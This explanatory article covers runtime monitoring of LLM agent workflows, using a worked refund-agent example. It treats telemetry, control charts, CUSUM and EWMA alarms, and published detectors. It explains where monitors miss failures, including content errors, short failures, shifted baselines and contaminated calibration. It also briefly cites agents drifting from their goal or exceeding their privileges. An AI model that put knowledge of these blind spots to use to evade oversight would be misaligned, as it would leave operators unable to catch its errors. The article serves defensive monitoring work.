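# Runtime monitoring of AI workflows: anomaly thresholds, silent failures and the limits of telemetry coverage

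## What is recorded and watched when an AI workflow runs

Runtime monitoring of an AI workflow means recording what the workflow does while it is in use and raising an alarm when the record differs from what its operators expect. An AI workflow here is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps. In a model call, the program sends text to the model and gets text back. In a tool call, the model asks for a piece of ordinary software, such as a database search or a payment service, and the program runs it. Larger workflows also contain handoffs, in which one agent (a model together with its instructions and tools) passes part of the task to another. A run is one execution of the whole workflow, from request to final result.

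In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's request, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. It makes 400 runs an hour, or 9,600 a day and 288,000 in 30 days. In 2% of runs a tool call ends in an error, usually because the payment service is slow and the first attempt times out. The agent then tries again and the customer gets the money. So even when the workflow is working normally, 192 runs a day contain a tool error, or about eight an hour.

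### The record of one run

Telemetry is the set of records that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open project that maintains a common format for such records, distinguishes logs, metrics and traces. A log is a message with a timestamp, and it need not belong to any particular request. For example, the payment service might write one line for each refund it accepts. A metric aggregates numeric data over a period, for example as the share of tool calls that failed in the past hour. A trace follows a single request through everything that handles it. It consists of spans, each of which covers one unit of work and has a name, a start and end time, and further details called attributes. The root span covers the whole request, and the spans beneath it cover the steps. A monitor reads all these records in time order, as an event stream.

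For one run of the refund agent the trace might look like this:

| Span | What happens in it | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_agent` | the whole run | 7.1 |
| → `chat` | the model reads the request and asks for the order | 1.3 |
| → `execute_tool lookup_order` | the shop's database returns the order | 0.2 |
| → `chat` | the model reads the order and asks for the policy check | 1.1 |
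| → `execute_tool check_policy` | the policy service returns a decision | 0.1 |
| → `chat` | the model asks for the payment | 1.6 |
| → `execute_tool issue_refund` | the payment service pays the customer | 0.9 |
| → `chat` | the model writes the confirmation | 1.8 |

The tool names and times are fictitious, but the nesting matches the real trace described in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. An `invoke_agent` span sits at the top, with a `chat` span for every model call and an `execute_tool` span for every tool call beneath it. At eight spans a run, this small workflow produces 76,800 spans a day.

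Each `chat` span normally records the model's name, the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the reason the model stopped, such as `stop` for a finished answer or `tool_calls` for a request to use a tool. The `error.type` attribute appears only if the operation ended in an error, with a value such as `timeout`. The same operations also produce two metrics, the duration of model calls and token use.

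Telemetry normally omits what the customer wrote and what the model answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results opt-in, so software following the specification leaves them out until an operator switches them on. They are opt-in because this content is often large and sensitive, so storing it costs money and may conflict with privacy rules. Operators who want prompts and outputs can write them onto the spans, which suits test environments best, or store them elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference on the span. The specification recommends the second option for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern.

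The default matters for the refund agent because the refund amount is an argument of the payment tool. A run that refunds 81.50 and a run that refunds 8,150 for the same order can therefore leave traces with the same spans in the same sequence and no errors.

A trace can also record handoffs between agents. Suppose the refund agent passes doubtful cases to a second agent that looks for fraud. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, advises that the calling agent should emit the `invoke_agent` span for the handoff, while the second agent emits its own `chat` and `execute_tool` spans under its own name. The handoff then appears in the trace as a separate step. A span exists only if the framework or the shop's own developers wrote the code that emits it, and that code is easy to forget for tools that an application calls directly.

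The names in the table may also change. OpenTelemetry still gives these conventions the status "Development" and, according to its notice *Moved*, now keeps them in a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI-gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and says the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. A newer copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an `invoke_workflow` operation and separates agents behind a remote service from agents in the same process. Older software is supposed to keep emitting the old names until someone opts in to the new ones. Two services in one company can therefore record the same step differently, and whoever writes the monitor's queries has to know about both versions.

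### Alarms, and how to score them

An alarm is a signal that something in the event stream needs attention. To raise one, a monitor needs a standard for what is normal. Many monitors use a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour, usually fitted to past runs. For tool errors in the refund workflow, the baseline is eight affected runs an hour, so an hour with 40 is far above it. An observation's anomaly score measures how far it is from the baseline, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold.

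Tool errors and failures are different things, though. A run with a timeout and a successful second attempt ends well. A run in which the agent refunds an order that the policy excludes has failed, and it may contain no tool error at all. Suppose that on one day 10 of the 9,600 runs are failures of this kind, and that a monitor which scores every run raises an alarm on 8 of them. It also raises an alarm on 96 of the 9,590 healthy runs. Three rates describe its work:

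- The detection rate is the share of real failures that raise an alarm: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that raise an alarm: 96 of 9,590, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures: 8 of 104, or just under 8%.

Healthy runs outnumber failures by 959 to 1, so a monitor that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of healthy runs raises about twelve false alarms for every real one. An employee who spends five minutes on each alarm will need more than eight and a half hours to find eight bad refunds. On a day with 100 failures and the same two rates, precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be about 46%. Precision depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor, so a figure from one workflow does not carry over to another.

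Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but generally causes the detector to miss some real failures too. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random failure a higher score than a random healthy run. With 10 failures and 9,590 healthy runs, there are 95,900 pairs. If the failure has the higher score in 86,310 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC is a fair way to rank detectors, but it ignores how rare failures are, so it is a poor guide to what the person on call will experience. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, only one alarm in thirteen may be real.

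### Monitoring, evaluation, guardrails and observability

To evaluate the agent before release, the shop's developers might write 500 test refund requests, decide the right outcome for each, and count how often the agent reaches it. Monitoring covers live requests, for which nobody has yet decided the right outcome. Customers, policies and payment services may also have changed since the tests.

A guardrail checks an action before it runs and can block it. If the payment tool rejects any refund larger than the price of the order, the refund of 8,150 never happens and no alarm is needed. In an account on the website of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, engineers who run agents in production put such limits first: caps on the number of iterations, a limit on calls to each tool, and a block on identical consecutive calls. Alerts come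 second because an agent in a tight loop can use up its budget in seconds, before any alert reaches a person.

Monitoring and guardrails can overlap, since a monitor that halts a run before the payment acts as a guardrail. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts an automated system as real-time failure detection if it tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts execution or brings in a human. According to the report, the need for such detection depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether they can be undone, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. The refund agent is a mixed case by those criteria. Its tools are few and fixed, which makes it easier to oversee, but it handles financial data, and the report lists financial transactions among irreversible actions. An alarm that arrives after a wrong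 payment is too late for that payment, but it can help prevent errors in the next few hundred.

Observability, the broadest of these terms, means that people can ask questions about a system from outside, without knowing its inner workings, including questions nobody thought of when they built it. Monitoring means repeatedly asking a fixed set of questions. The engineers on the CNCF site therefore alert on metrics and debug with traces, because traces hold too much detail for alerting and metrics hold too little for finding a cause.

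### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a threshold on a statistic. The CNCF account recommends an alert whenever one session costs more than some multiple of the agent's rolling average. If an average refund run costs two cents and the multiple is five, any run above ten cents triggers the alert. This catches gradual problems that stay under hard limits, such as a conversation history that keeps growing or requests that go to a more expensive model than intended. It does not catch a wrong refund that costs the usual two cents to process.

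Monitors can also apply fixed rules to events, which need no baseline. For the refund agent, one such rule raises an alarm if a trace contains `issue_refund` without an earlier `check_policy`. The default telemetry is enough for this rule, which uses only tool names and their order. Another rule flags identical consecutive tool calls, which often mean that an agent is stuck. The default telemetry is not enough for this one because it omits the arguments. Without them, a monitor cannot establish that two calls were identical, and the rule would also flag every harmless retry after a timeout. Fixed rules take few resources to run and are easy to explain, but they detect only the problems their authors anticipated.

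An LLM judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the run succeeded or misbehaved. It might notice that the customer's letter describes a used item while the policy covers only unopened ones, which error counts and rules about span names would miss. To do this, it needs the letter in the record, and if the telemetry omits prompts, outputs and tool results, a judge has little more information than a rule does. It also requires at least one more model call for every run it reads, or 9,600 a day here, and because its verdicts are model outputs too, someone has to measure its detection and false-alarm rates. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a standard event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for storing an evaluator's scores and explanations, but Wang points out that the event only carries the result and the evaluation has to happen elsewhere.

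Organisations can combine the three. The engineers on the CNCF site run an automated review of completed traces that checks duration, cost, number of tool calls and signs of looping. People then read only the flagged sessions, because they could not read all of the hundreds that run each day. The shop, with 9,600 runs a day, has an even greater need for automated filtering.

### How many organisations monitor their agents

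Good figures on this are scarce, and those in circulation come from surveys commissioned by vendors of monitoring software. The largest from 2026, by Splunk, covered 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 85% of them call it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% say they can reliably catch it. The 58% reflects respondents' opinion of their own abilities, not a measured detection rate. About half say their tools were not built to monitor AI.

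In the same survey, 38% say their organisation has not decided who is responsible for monitoring AI, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 42% say their main difficulty is that the job belongs to a different team. Observability already costs more than the infrastructure it covers in 57% of the organisations, which gives them a standing reason to record less.

Dynatrace puts the use of observability for agents at 54% during development, 69% during implementation and 57% once the agents are in operation. These figures appear to come from its 2026 survey of 919 senior leaders at companies with annual revenues of at least $100 million, so they leave out smaller firms. An older New Relic survey found that the use of monitoring for AI systems in general rose from 42% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. If these numbers are roughly right, somewhat more than half of large companies with agents in operation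 have some observability in place, though some of them may monitor only a small fraction of their agents.

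## How a threshold turns events into an alarm

To set up a threshold alarm, engineers choose a quantity to measure (such as tool errors per hour), fit a baseline to data from a healthy period, and decide how to compute the anomaly score and where to put the threshold. The oldest methods come from factories, which have used them on production lines for a century, and monitors for AI agents still use them.

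### Shewhart's three-sigma limit

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced the control chart in 1924. The chart plots a measurement over time, with a line at the mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation, written σ or "sigma", describes how far values typically lie from their mean. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause.

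For the refund agent, the quantity is the number of runs per hour that contain a tool error. The mean is 8, which is 2% of 400 runs. If errors occur independently across runs, the standard deviation is the square root of 400 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 2.8. The upper limit is 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4, so an hour with 17 or more such runs raises an alarm. The lower limit would be −0.4, but a count can't be negative, so this chart detects only increases.

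If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 99.73% of them fall within three standard deviations of the mean. A healthy process therefore produces about one false alarm per 370 checks, or one every 15 days if the checks are hourly. Error counts do not quite follow a normal distribution, because they can rise far above 8 but cannot fall below zero. An exact calculation shows that the refund agent makes 17 or more errors in one of every 297 healthy hours, which means about one false alarm every 12 days.

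Wheeler's *Why Three-Sigma Limits?* traces the choice of three sigma to economics. Shewhart wanted limits beyond which "looking for an assignable cause is worthwhile". An assignable cause is a specific one, such as a broken payment service, rather than the ordinary variation of a healthy process. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what a missed problem costs, so the shop might reasonably choose a limit other than three sigma.

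The table compares three limits for the shop, assuming independent errors and 720 hourly checks in 30 days. It covers two possible problems. In the milder one, the error rate rises from 2% to 2.7%, which raises the mean by one standard deviation. In the other, the error rate doubles to 4%.

| Alarm at | False alarms in 30 days | Average delay at a 2.7% error rate | Average delay at a 4% error rate |
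|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more errors | 24 | 5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 17 or more errors | 2.4 | 21 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 20 or more errors | 0.15 | 144 hours | 5.5 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 17 to 14 shortens the delay for the milder problem by 16 hours but produces ten times as many false alarms. Raising it to 20 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the milder problem then goes unnoticed for six days on average. Every row uses the same data and baseline. Changing the threshold cannot remove this trade-off, but a better score can reduce it.

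### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart compares each hour with the limits separately. Twenty consecutive hours with 12 errors each would therefore raise no alarm, although a healthy workflow would almost never produce them. The engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that points within the limits do not prove that a process is healthy. Its example is a chart where the first 25 points fall above the centre line and the last five fall below it.

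Extra rules can target such patterns, for example by raising an alarm after a set number of consecutive points on the same side of the mean, but each rule produces false alarms of its own. The alternative is a score that carries evidence forward from one check to the next.

The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does this. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. It first converts each measurement into a standardised deviation z, which is the measurement minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. An hour with 12 errors has z = (12 − 8)/2.8 = 1.43. The running sum S then follows the rule

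`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)`

and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every check. Because of it, ordinary variation around the mean tends to pull the sum back towards zero, while a lasting shift larger than k makes it grow. The maximum with zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit that a later problem would first have to use up.

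With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine hours at the shop might go as follows. The error rate rises at the start of hour 3.

| Hour | Errors | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −0.36 | −0.86 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.79 | 1.29 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 1.93 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 3.57 |
| 8 | 11 | 1.07 | 0.57 | 4.14 |
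| 9 | 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.07 |

The alarm comes in hour 9, the seventh hour of the problem. No single hour comes near the Shewhart limit of 17, and hour 6 looks normal.

The choice of k determines which shifts the chart detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting k to half the size of the shift one wants to detect. This gives the shortest average delay for that shift among charts with the same rate of false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. A smaller k suits smaller shifts but makes the chart slower to react to large ones. Once k is fixed, h sets the balance between delay and false alarms, as the limit does on a Shewhart chart.

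An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, reaches a similar result by smoothing. After each check the monitor computes a new average E from the latest measurement x and the previous average:

`E_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·E_(t−1)`

With λ = 0.2, the latest hour gets 20% of the weight, the hour before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. Smoothing reduces random variation, so the limits can be much closer to the mean. After the first few checks, they settle at a distance of L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)) on either side of the mean, where L replaces the 3 in Shewhart's limits. For the refund agent, with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the upper limit is 10.7 errors. In the table above, the smoothed count reaches 10.5 in hour 8 and 10.8 in hour 9, so the EWMA raises its alarm in hour 9, the same hour as the CUSUM.

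The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the three charts on normally distributed data, using the average number of checks before an alarm. The first row is for a healthy process, where a larger number means fewer false alarms. In the other rows, a smaller number is better.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, three sigma | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
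|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM takes about 10 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the Shewhart chart takes about 44. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both on the same data.

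The CUSUM's advantage is smaller for the refund agent. The agent's error counts vary more as their mean rises, so the Shewhart limit of 17 detects the rise to 2.7% after 21 hours instead of 44. The CUSUM's delay stays near 10 hours because it depends mostly on how far the mean has moved.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared the EWMA with the Shewhart chart, setting each to give one false alarm in 500 checks. After a shift of one standard deviation, the EWMA took an average of 10.9 checks to raise an alarm, and the Shewhart chart took 54.6. In their worked example, the mean of a simulated series shifts after the tenth observation. The EWMA and a CUSUM both raise an alarm at the sixteenth, but the Shewhart chart raises none in the whole series, which ends at the nineteenth. They conclude that the EWMA and the CUSUM perform about equally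 well, so staff can use whichever they find easier to read. The EWMA has the small advantage that its value is in the original units, errors per hour.

S normally starts at zero. Starting it at h/2 is useful after a new release because it makes the CUSUM more sensitive during its first checks, when a faulty release would do its damage. In the textbook chapter, this head start reduces the average delay from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while false alarms come every 430 checks instead of every 465.

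### Thresholds from healthy runs

The charts above need a mean, a standard deviation and a roughly normal distribution, but many quantities in an agent's telemetry do not have a distribution close to normal. Token counts and durations, for instance, are often heavily skewed, and nobody knows in advance how a machine-learning model's scores will be distributed.

A quantile threshold avoids the problem. The shop collects, say, 1,000 runs known to be healthy, computes the anomaly score of each, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If it sets the threshold at the 990th score, ten of the healthy runs lie above it. Future healthy runs should then exceed it about 1% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. At 9,600 runs a day, that still means about 96 false alarms daily. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores in the sample,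 so a reliable estimate needs many more runs.

The score and the false-alarm rate also have to apply to the same unit. A refund run has seven steps, counting model calls and tool calls. If the monitor scores every step and 1% of healthy steps exceed the threshold, up to 7% of healthy runs could raise an alarm, which would be more than 600 runs a day. To keep the rate at 1% of runs, the shop should compute the quantile from the highest score in each healthy run.

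Thresholds in use can be much simpler than this. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents build and operate scientific computing workflows. Its monitor flags a step that has run for at least ten minutes and has taken five times longer than its median successful duration in the current run and the previous five runs of the workflow. Thareja and colleagues added the check after a test in which a data-fetch step that usually takes seconds held a worker for forty minutes while the page for the run showed no failure.

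The rule needs both conditions. Without the ten-minute minimum, a step that normally takes two seconds would raise an alarm after ten seconds, when the cause is probably just a slow network. Without the multiple, every step that legitimately takes an hour would raise one. Using the median also keeps the baseline stable, because one stuck step in the history barely changes it but can greatly increase a mean. The shop could use the same rule with different numbers. Its payment call takes 0.9 seconds, so a minimum of 20 seconds would make more sense than ten minutes.

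### A monitor for the steps of an agent run

An error count or a duration describes one aspect of a run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the CUSUM to many features of every step at once. The method is meant to raise an alarm during a run without using a second language model or examples of failures.

The monitor records 43 numbers for each step, in three groups that Dubey calls channels:

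- Thirty-two numbers encode the text that the step produced. They come from a fixed formula applied to groups of three letters, so this needs no language model.
- Four describe how uncertain the model was about the words it chose.
- Seven describe the action: its type, how long it took, how long the output was, and whether there was an error.

A small neural network predicts the numbers for the next step from the steps so far. Dubey trains it only on healthy runs. It is an echo-state network, in which the internal connections are random and stay fixed, so only the final layer has to be fitted. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a more conventional network, which makes it quick to refit the baseline for each deployment.

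A step's surprise is the difference between the predicted and actual step, relative to the usual errors in healthy runs. Each channel has its own CUSUM, which adds the surprise and subtracts an allowance at every step. The run's anomaly score is the highest of the three sums. Separate sums matter because a change in the four uncertainty numbers would hardly show in an average over all 43. Dubey sets the threshold at a quantile of the highest scores in healthy runs, chosen to allow false alarms in 5% of them.

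The CUSUMs mattered more than the network. When Dubey used the same separate CUSUMs with a conventional recurrent network, that combination did better than the echo-state network. The whole calculation takes under a millisecond per step, so an operator could use it on every run.

#### Detection by type of failure

Dubey tested this monitor on nine collections of agent runs, into which he had deliberately introduced failures. Not every collection contains every type.

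| Failure | What happens | Detection rate across collections |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | the agent repeats the same steps | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Tool cascade | one tool error leads to others | 0.17 to 1.00 |
| Goal drift | the agent turns to a different task | 0.66 to 0.86 in four of five |
| Malformed result | a tool returns garbled data | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document | a search returns an irrelevant document | 0.00 to 0.20 |

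The monitor is good at detecting failures that change the agent's behaviour, such as a loop, which repeats actions and text, or a tool cascade, which produces errors and retries. A wrong document may not change the agent's behaviour in these ways. If the refund agent's policy service returned the rules for another product category, the agent would read them, reach a decision and issue the payment in the usual seven steps. The prediction error would stay low because the run would resemble healthy ones.

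In response, Dubey added nine features that describe the content of tool results, such as whether a result shares words with the query. Detection rose from 0.27 to 0.58 for content failures and from 0.74 to 0.79 for behavioural failures. This improvement requires tool results in the telemetry, but OpenTelemetry leaves them out by default. Removing the uncertainty numbers made no measurable difference in the four collections where Dubey tried it, which is useful because some commercial providers withhold those numbers.

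Memory of earlier steps helps a monitor more when a run continues for longer after a failure starts. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with a memoryless one, which scores each step by its distance from healthy steps, over 1,002 runs with introduced failures. The echo-state monitor's detection rate was only 0.09 higher when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, but 0.40 higher when nine or more did. In a refund run, a failure at the policy check leaves three steps, one of which is the payment. Adding up evidence within a run is therefore of little use to the shop, but the shop can still add up evidence across runs, as the CUSUM on hourly errors does.

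Results on runs from other projects were weaker. AFTraj-2K is a public collection in which 61% of the failures end within three steps of their start. The monitor's AUROC on it was 0.745, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. A detector can score failures above healthy runs fairly often and still score few of them above the most unusual healthy runs. On ATBench, a second public collection, the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. It caught about half of those in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but under 4% of those involving inaccurate information.

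Dubey also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge runs from one of his collections. The judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, while the monitor caught every case with corrupted context. These results support running both, at least where the cost of a judge is acceptable. On another set of runs, simple checks that recomputed the final total from the tool results caught 60% of failures without a false alarm. The monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs.

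All these numbers are best treated as provisional. Nobody else appears to have replicated the work, though Dubey has released the code and the recorded runs. The preprint is also inconsistent about how many of its 2,823 runs used real tools, giving 770 in the introduction and all of them in a later section. The monitor did much worse on the few failures that arose naturally, and a threshold from one model's runs failed on another's. Still, the order of the failure types is plausible because it follows from what the features measure.

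### Why published accuracies differ so much

Some earlier results look far better. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded several thousand traces from a stock-market assistant and 894 from a research and writing assistant. They computed 16 features per trace, including token counts, durations and the number of steps. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and learns from labelled examples, reached 98% accuracy on the stock-market traces and 95% on the others. SVDD, which learns a boundary around healthy traces only, reached 96% and 90%.

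These figures depend heavily on what counted as a failure. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace as anomalous if it contained an error, if it departed from the path an expert had set for the request, or if any agent or tool ran more than once. Under those rules, the refund agent's 192 daily runs with a timeout and a successful retry would all be anomalies. The rules also overlap with the features used for detection. Counts of tool calls and steps, which were among the most important features for both methods, provide most of the information needed to recognise a trace with repeated calls. The anomalies that both methods missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without errors or repetition, so all their features had normal values.

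The proportion of anomalous traces also affects what share of alarms are real. More than 60% of the test traces were anomalous, whereas about one refund run in a thousand fails. SVDD's precision and recall on the stock-market traces imply that it wrongly flagged about 9 of 271 healthy ones, or 3.3%. At the same rates, the shop would get about 320 false alarms a day and catch nine or ten bad refunds. Although the detector has 96% accuracy, only 3% of its alarms would be real.

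*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of failure and obtained much lower scores. The benchmark, from September, consists of 5,200 traces in which several agents work together to solve puzzles modelled on an escape room. Each puzzle is made up of small tasks with known answers, such as doing arithmetic, tracing code or reading an instrument, so a program can check whether each step was right without human or model judges. Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, generated the traces.

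Ma and colleagues then tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 individual steps, about a fifth of them wrong. The results depended mainly on how many labelled errors a method had learned from:

| What the method learned from | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No training on these traces (a language model reads the step) | 0.60 |
| Healthy steps only | 0.70 |
| A few labelled errors (5%) | 0.80 |
| Full labels | 0.88 |

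Most organisations fit one of the first two rows, because they have plenty of apparently healthy runs and few labelled failures. A method that represents the agents' interactions as a graph has the best figure in the second row, but another graph method scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Larger language models were not clearly better than smaller ones when given no examples, and they cost about a hundred times as much as the conventional detectors.

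Planning errors were the hardest to detect. When agents chose the wrong puzzle to work on next, the average AUROC across methods was 0.51, practically chance. Such a step looks like any other and is wrong only because of how the puzzles depend on each other. Detectors also tended to miss the first error in a chain and do better on those in the middle, after damage had begun to accumulate. Detectors that had no labelled errors to learn from were often worse at catching mistakes that ruined a puzzle than harmless ones.

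The 0.88 and the 98% are not directly comparable, because the first is an AUROC for single steps, the second is an accuracy for whole traces, and the two groups defined failure differently. The MAADBench definition is more relevant to the shop, because a correct refund matters more to it than a regular path.

Its AUROC scores also imply modest detection rates. If the anomaly scores of healthy runs and of failures are both normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch about 6% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with 0.88 would catch about 25%. With ten bad refunds a day, the better detector would catch two or three of them and raise 96 false alarms.

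## How a threshold comes to be set wrongly

If a threshold is too low, healthy runs raise alarms, and the people who check those alarms will notice within a day. A threshold that is too high lets failures pass without an alarm, so the monitor appears to be working well, and this can last for months because nothing prompts anyone to look. Both errors usually come from ordinary decisions about which runs to base the threshold on and how to count events.

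### A baseline from another deployment

Dubey fitted his monitor, which adds up prediction errors over the steps of a run, to healthy runs of the language model Qwen 2.5. He then used it on runs of another model, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and introduced failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After he recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the Llama failures were not unusually hard to detect.

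This probably happened because the score measured distance from Qwen's normal behaviour. Llama words its answers differently, so all its runs were far from that baseline, and a failure added little to the distance. If the refund shop replaced its model overnight and kept the old baseline, a 75% false-alarm rate would mean about 7,200 false alarms the next day.

In other cases a monitor still ranks runs correctly after a change, but its threshold no longer fits. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a new model adds the same amount to every score, even though the threshold is now wrong. Suppose healthy runs at the shop have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failures have the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The shop sets its threshold at 2.33 so that 1% of healthy runs cause false alarms.

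| Change in every score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| up by 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 95% |
| down by 1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |

An upward shift produces about 3,600 false alarms a day, which nobody could overlook. A downward shift cuts false alarms from 96 a day to four. Staff might see this as an improvement, even though the monitor now misses 91% of failures.

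The length of failures can have a similar effect. On AFTraj-2K, the outside collection where Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures, most failures ended before the running sum could reach the threshold. When at most three steps followed the start of a failure, the monitor caught none. When nine or more steps followed, it caught 51%, but only 53 of the 771 failures were that long.

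Some changes do less damage. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Their monitor measures how far a model's activations, the internal values it computes before each step, lie from a baseline of successful runs. After they changed the airline agent's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, the AUROC was 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. They still advise calibrating each deployment separately and rechecking it regularly, because a baseline does not reliably hold after a change of agent.

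Dubey goes further and wants the healthy runs to come from exactly the conditions in use, including the temperature, tools and usual response times. Even this may not be enough, because in one of his tests 36% of healthy runs still raised an alarm when the baseline came from runs at the same temperature. That test had only 55 runs in total, which may be part of the reason.

### Too few healthy runs

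Suppose the shop wants at most 5% of healthy runs to raise an alarm, and sets its threshold at the highest score in a sample of healthy runs. The threshold will be too low if every run in the sample happens to come from the lower-scoring 95%. For n independent runs, the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The shop therefore needs 59 healthy runs before it can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is under 5%. The same calculation gives the numbers for other samples:

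| Healthy runs in the sample | Average false-alarm rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 15 | 6% | 18% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum for a baseline. If the shop set its threshold at the highest score from 15 such runs, it could not rule out 1,700 false alarms a day.

A small sample can also give false reassurance. A sample of 59 healthy runs has a 6% chance of including one from the most extreme 0.1%. If the threshold were set at that run's score, the shop would get fewer than ten false alarms a day, but it would also miss failures that a threshold set from a typical sample would catch.

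Ranking runs by score takes much less data than setting a threshold. When Naagarajan and Streif reduced their baseline from 21 successful runs to five, the AUROC of the activation score stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. They conclude that a few tens of runs are enough to set up the baseline, which is reasonable for the mean and standard deviation because these depend on all the runs in the sample. A threshold depends on the few highest scores, so setting one takes far more runs than the AUROC results suggest.

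Healthy runs may also be hard to obtain. A Qwen agent completed only three of 50 airline tasks, and Naagarajan and Streif estimate that they would have needed about a thousand runs to collect 64 successes. The agents that most need a monitor therefore produce the fewest healthy runs for calibrating it. The shop has plenty of runs, but someone has to confirm that each sampled run was healthy. At five minutes a run, checking 59 takes about five hours and checking 299 takes about 25. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the whole range of normal use, so 299 runs from a single quiet day would not be enough.

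### Failures in the baseline

The shop could avoid the checking by treating every run without an error as healthy, but silent failures would then enter the baseline. In the earlier example, healthy scores are around 0 and failures around 2. If 5% of the sample are failures, the 99th percentile of the sample rises from 2.33 to 2.95. The detection rate falls from 37% to 17% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.16%, but the staff again see only that there are fewer false alarms.

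This effect is negligible at the shop's usual rate of ten failures in 9,600 runs. It becomes serious if the shop collects its baseline during a fault. For example, if the policy service is returning the wrong rules for a whole product category at the time, the monitor will treat wrong refunds in that category as normal.

Some scores tolerate such contamination better than others. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their baseline until 30% of its runs were failures. The AUROC of the activation score hardly changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while that of a score based on the run's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation baseline averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run are normal. The text baseline has one entry per run, so each failed run counts in full. However, AUROC measures only how well a score ranks runs. A threshold at a high quantile can still move up when failures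 enter the sample, even if the ranking stays the same.

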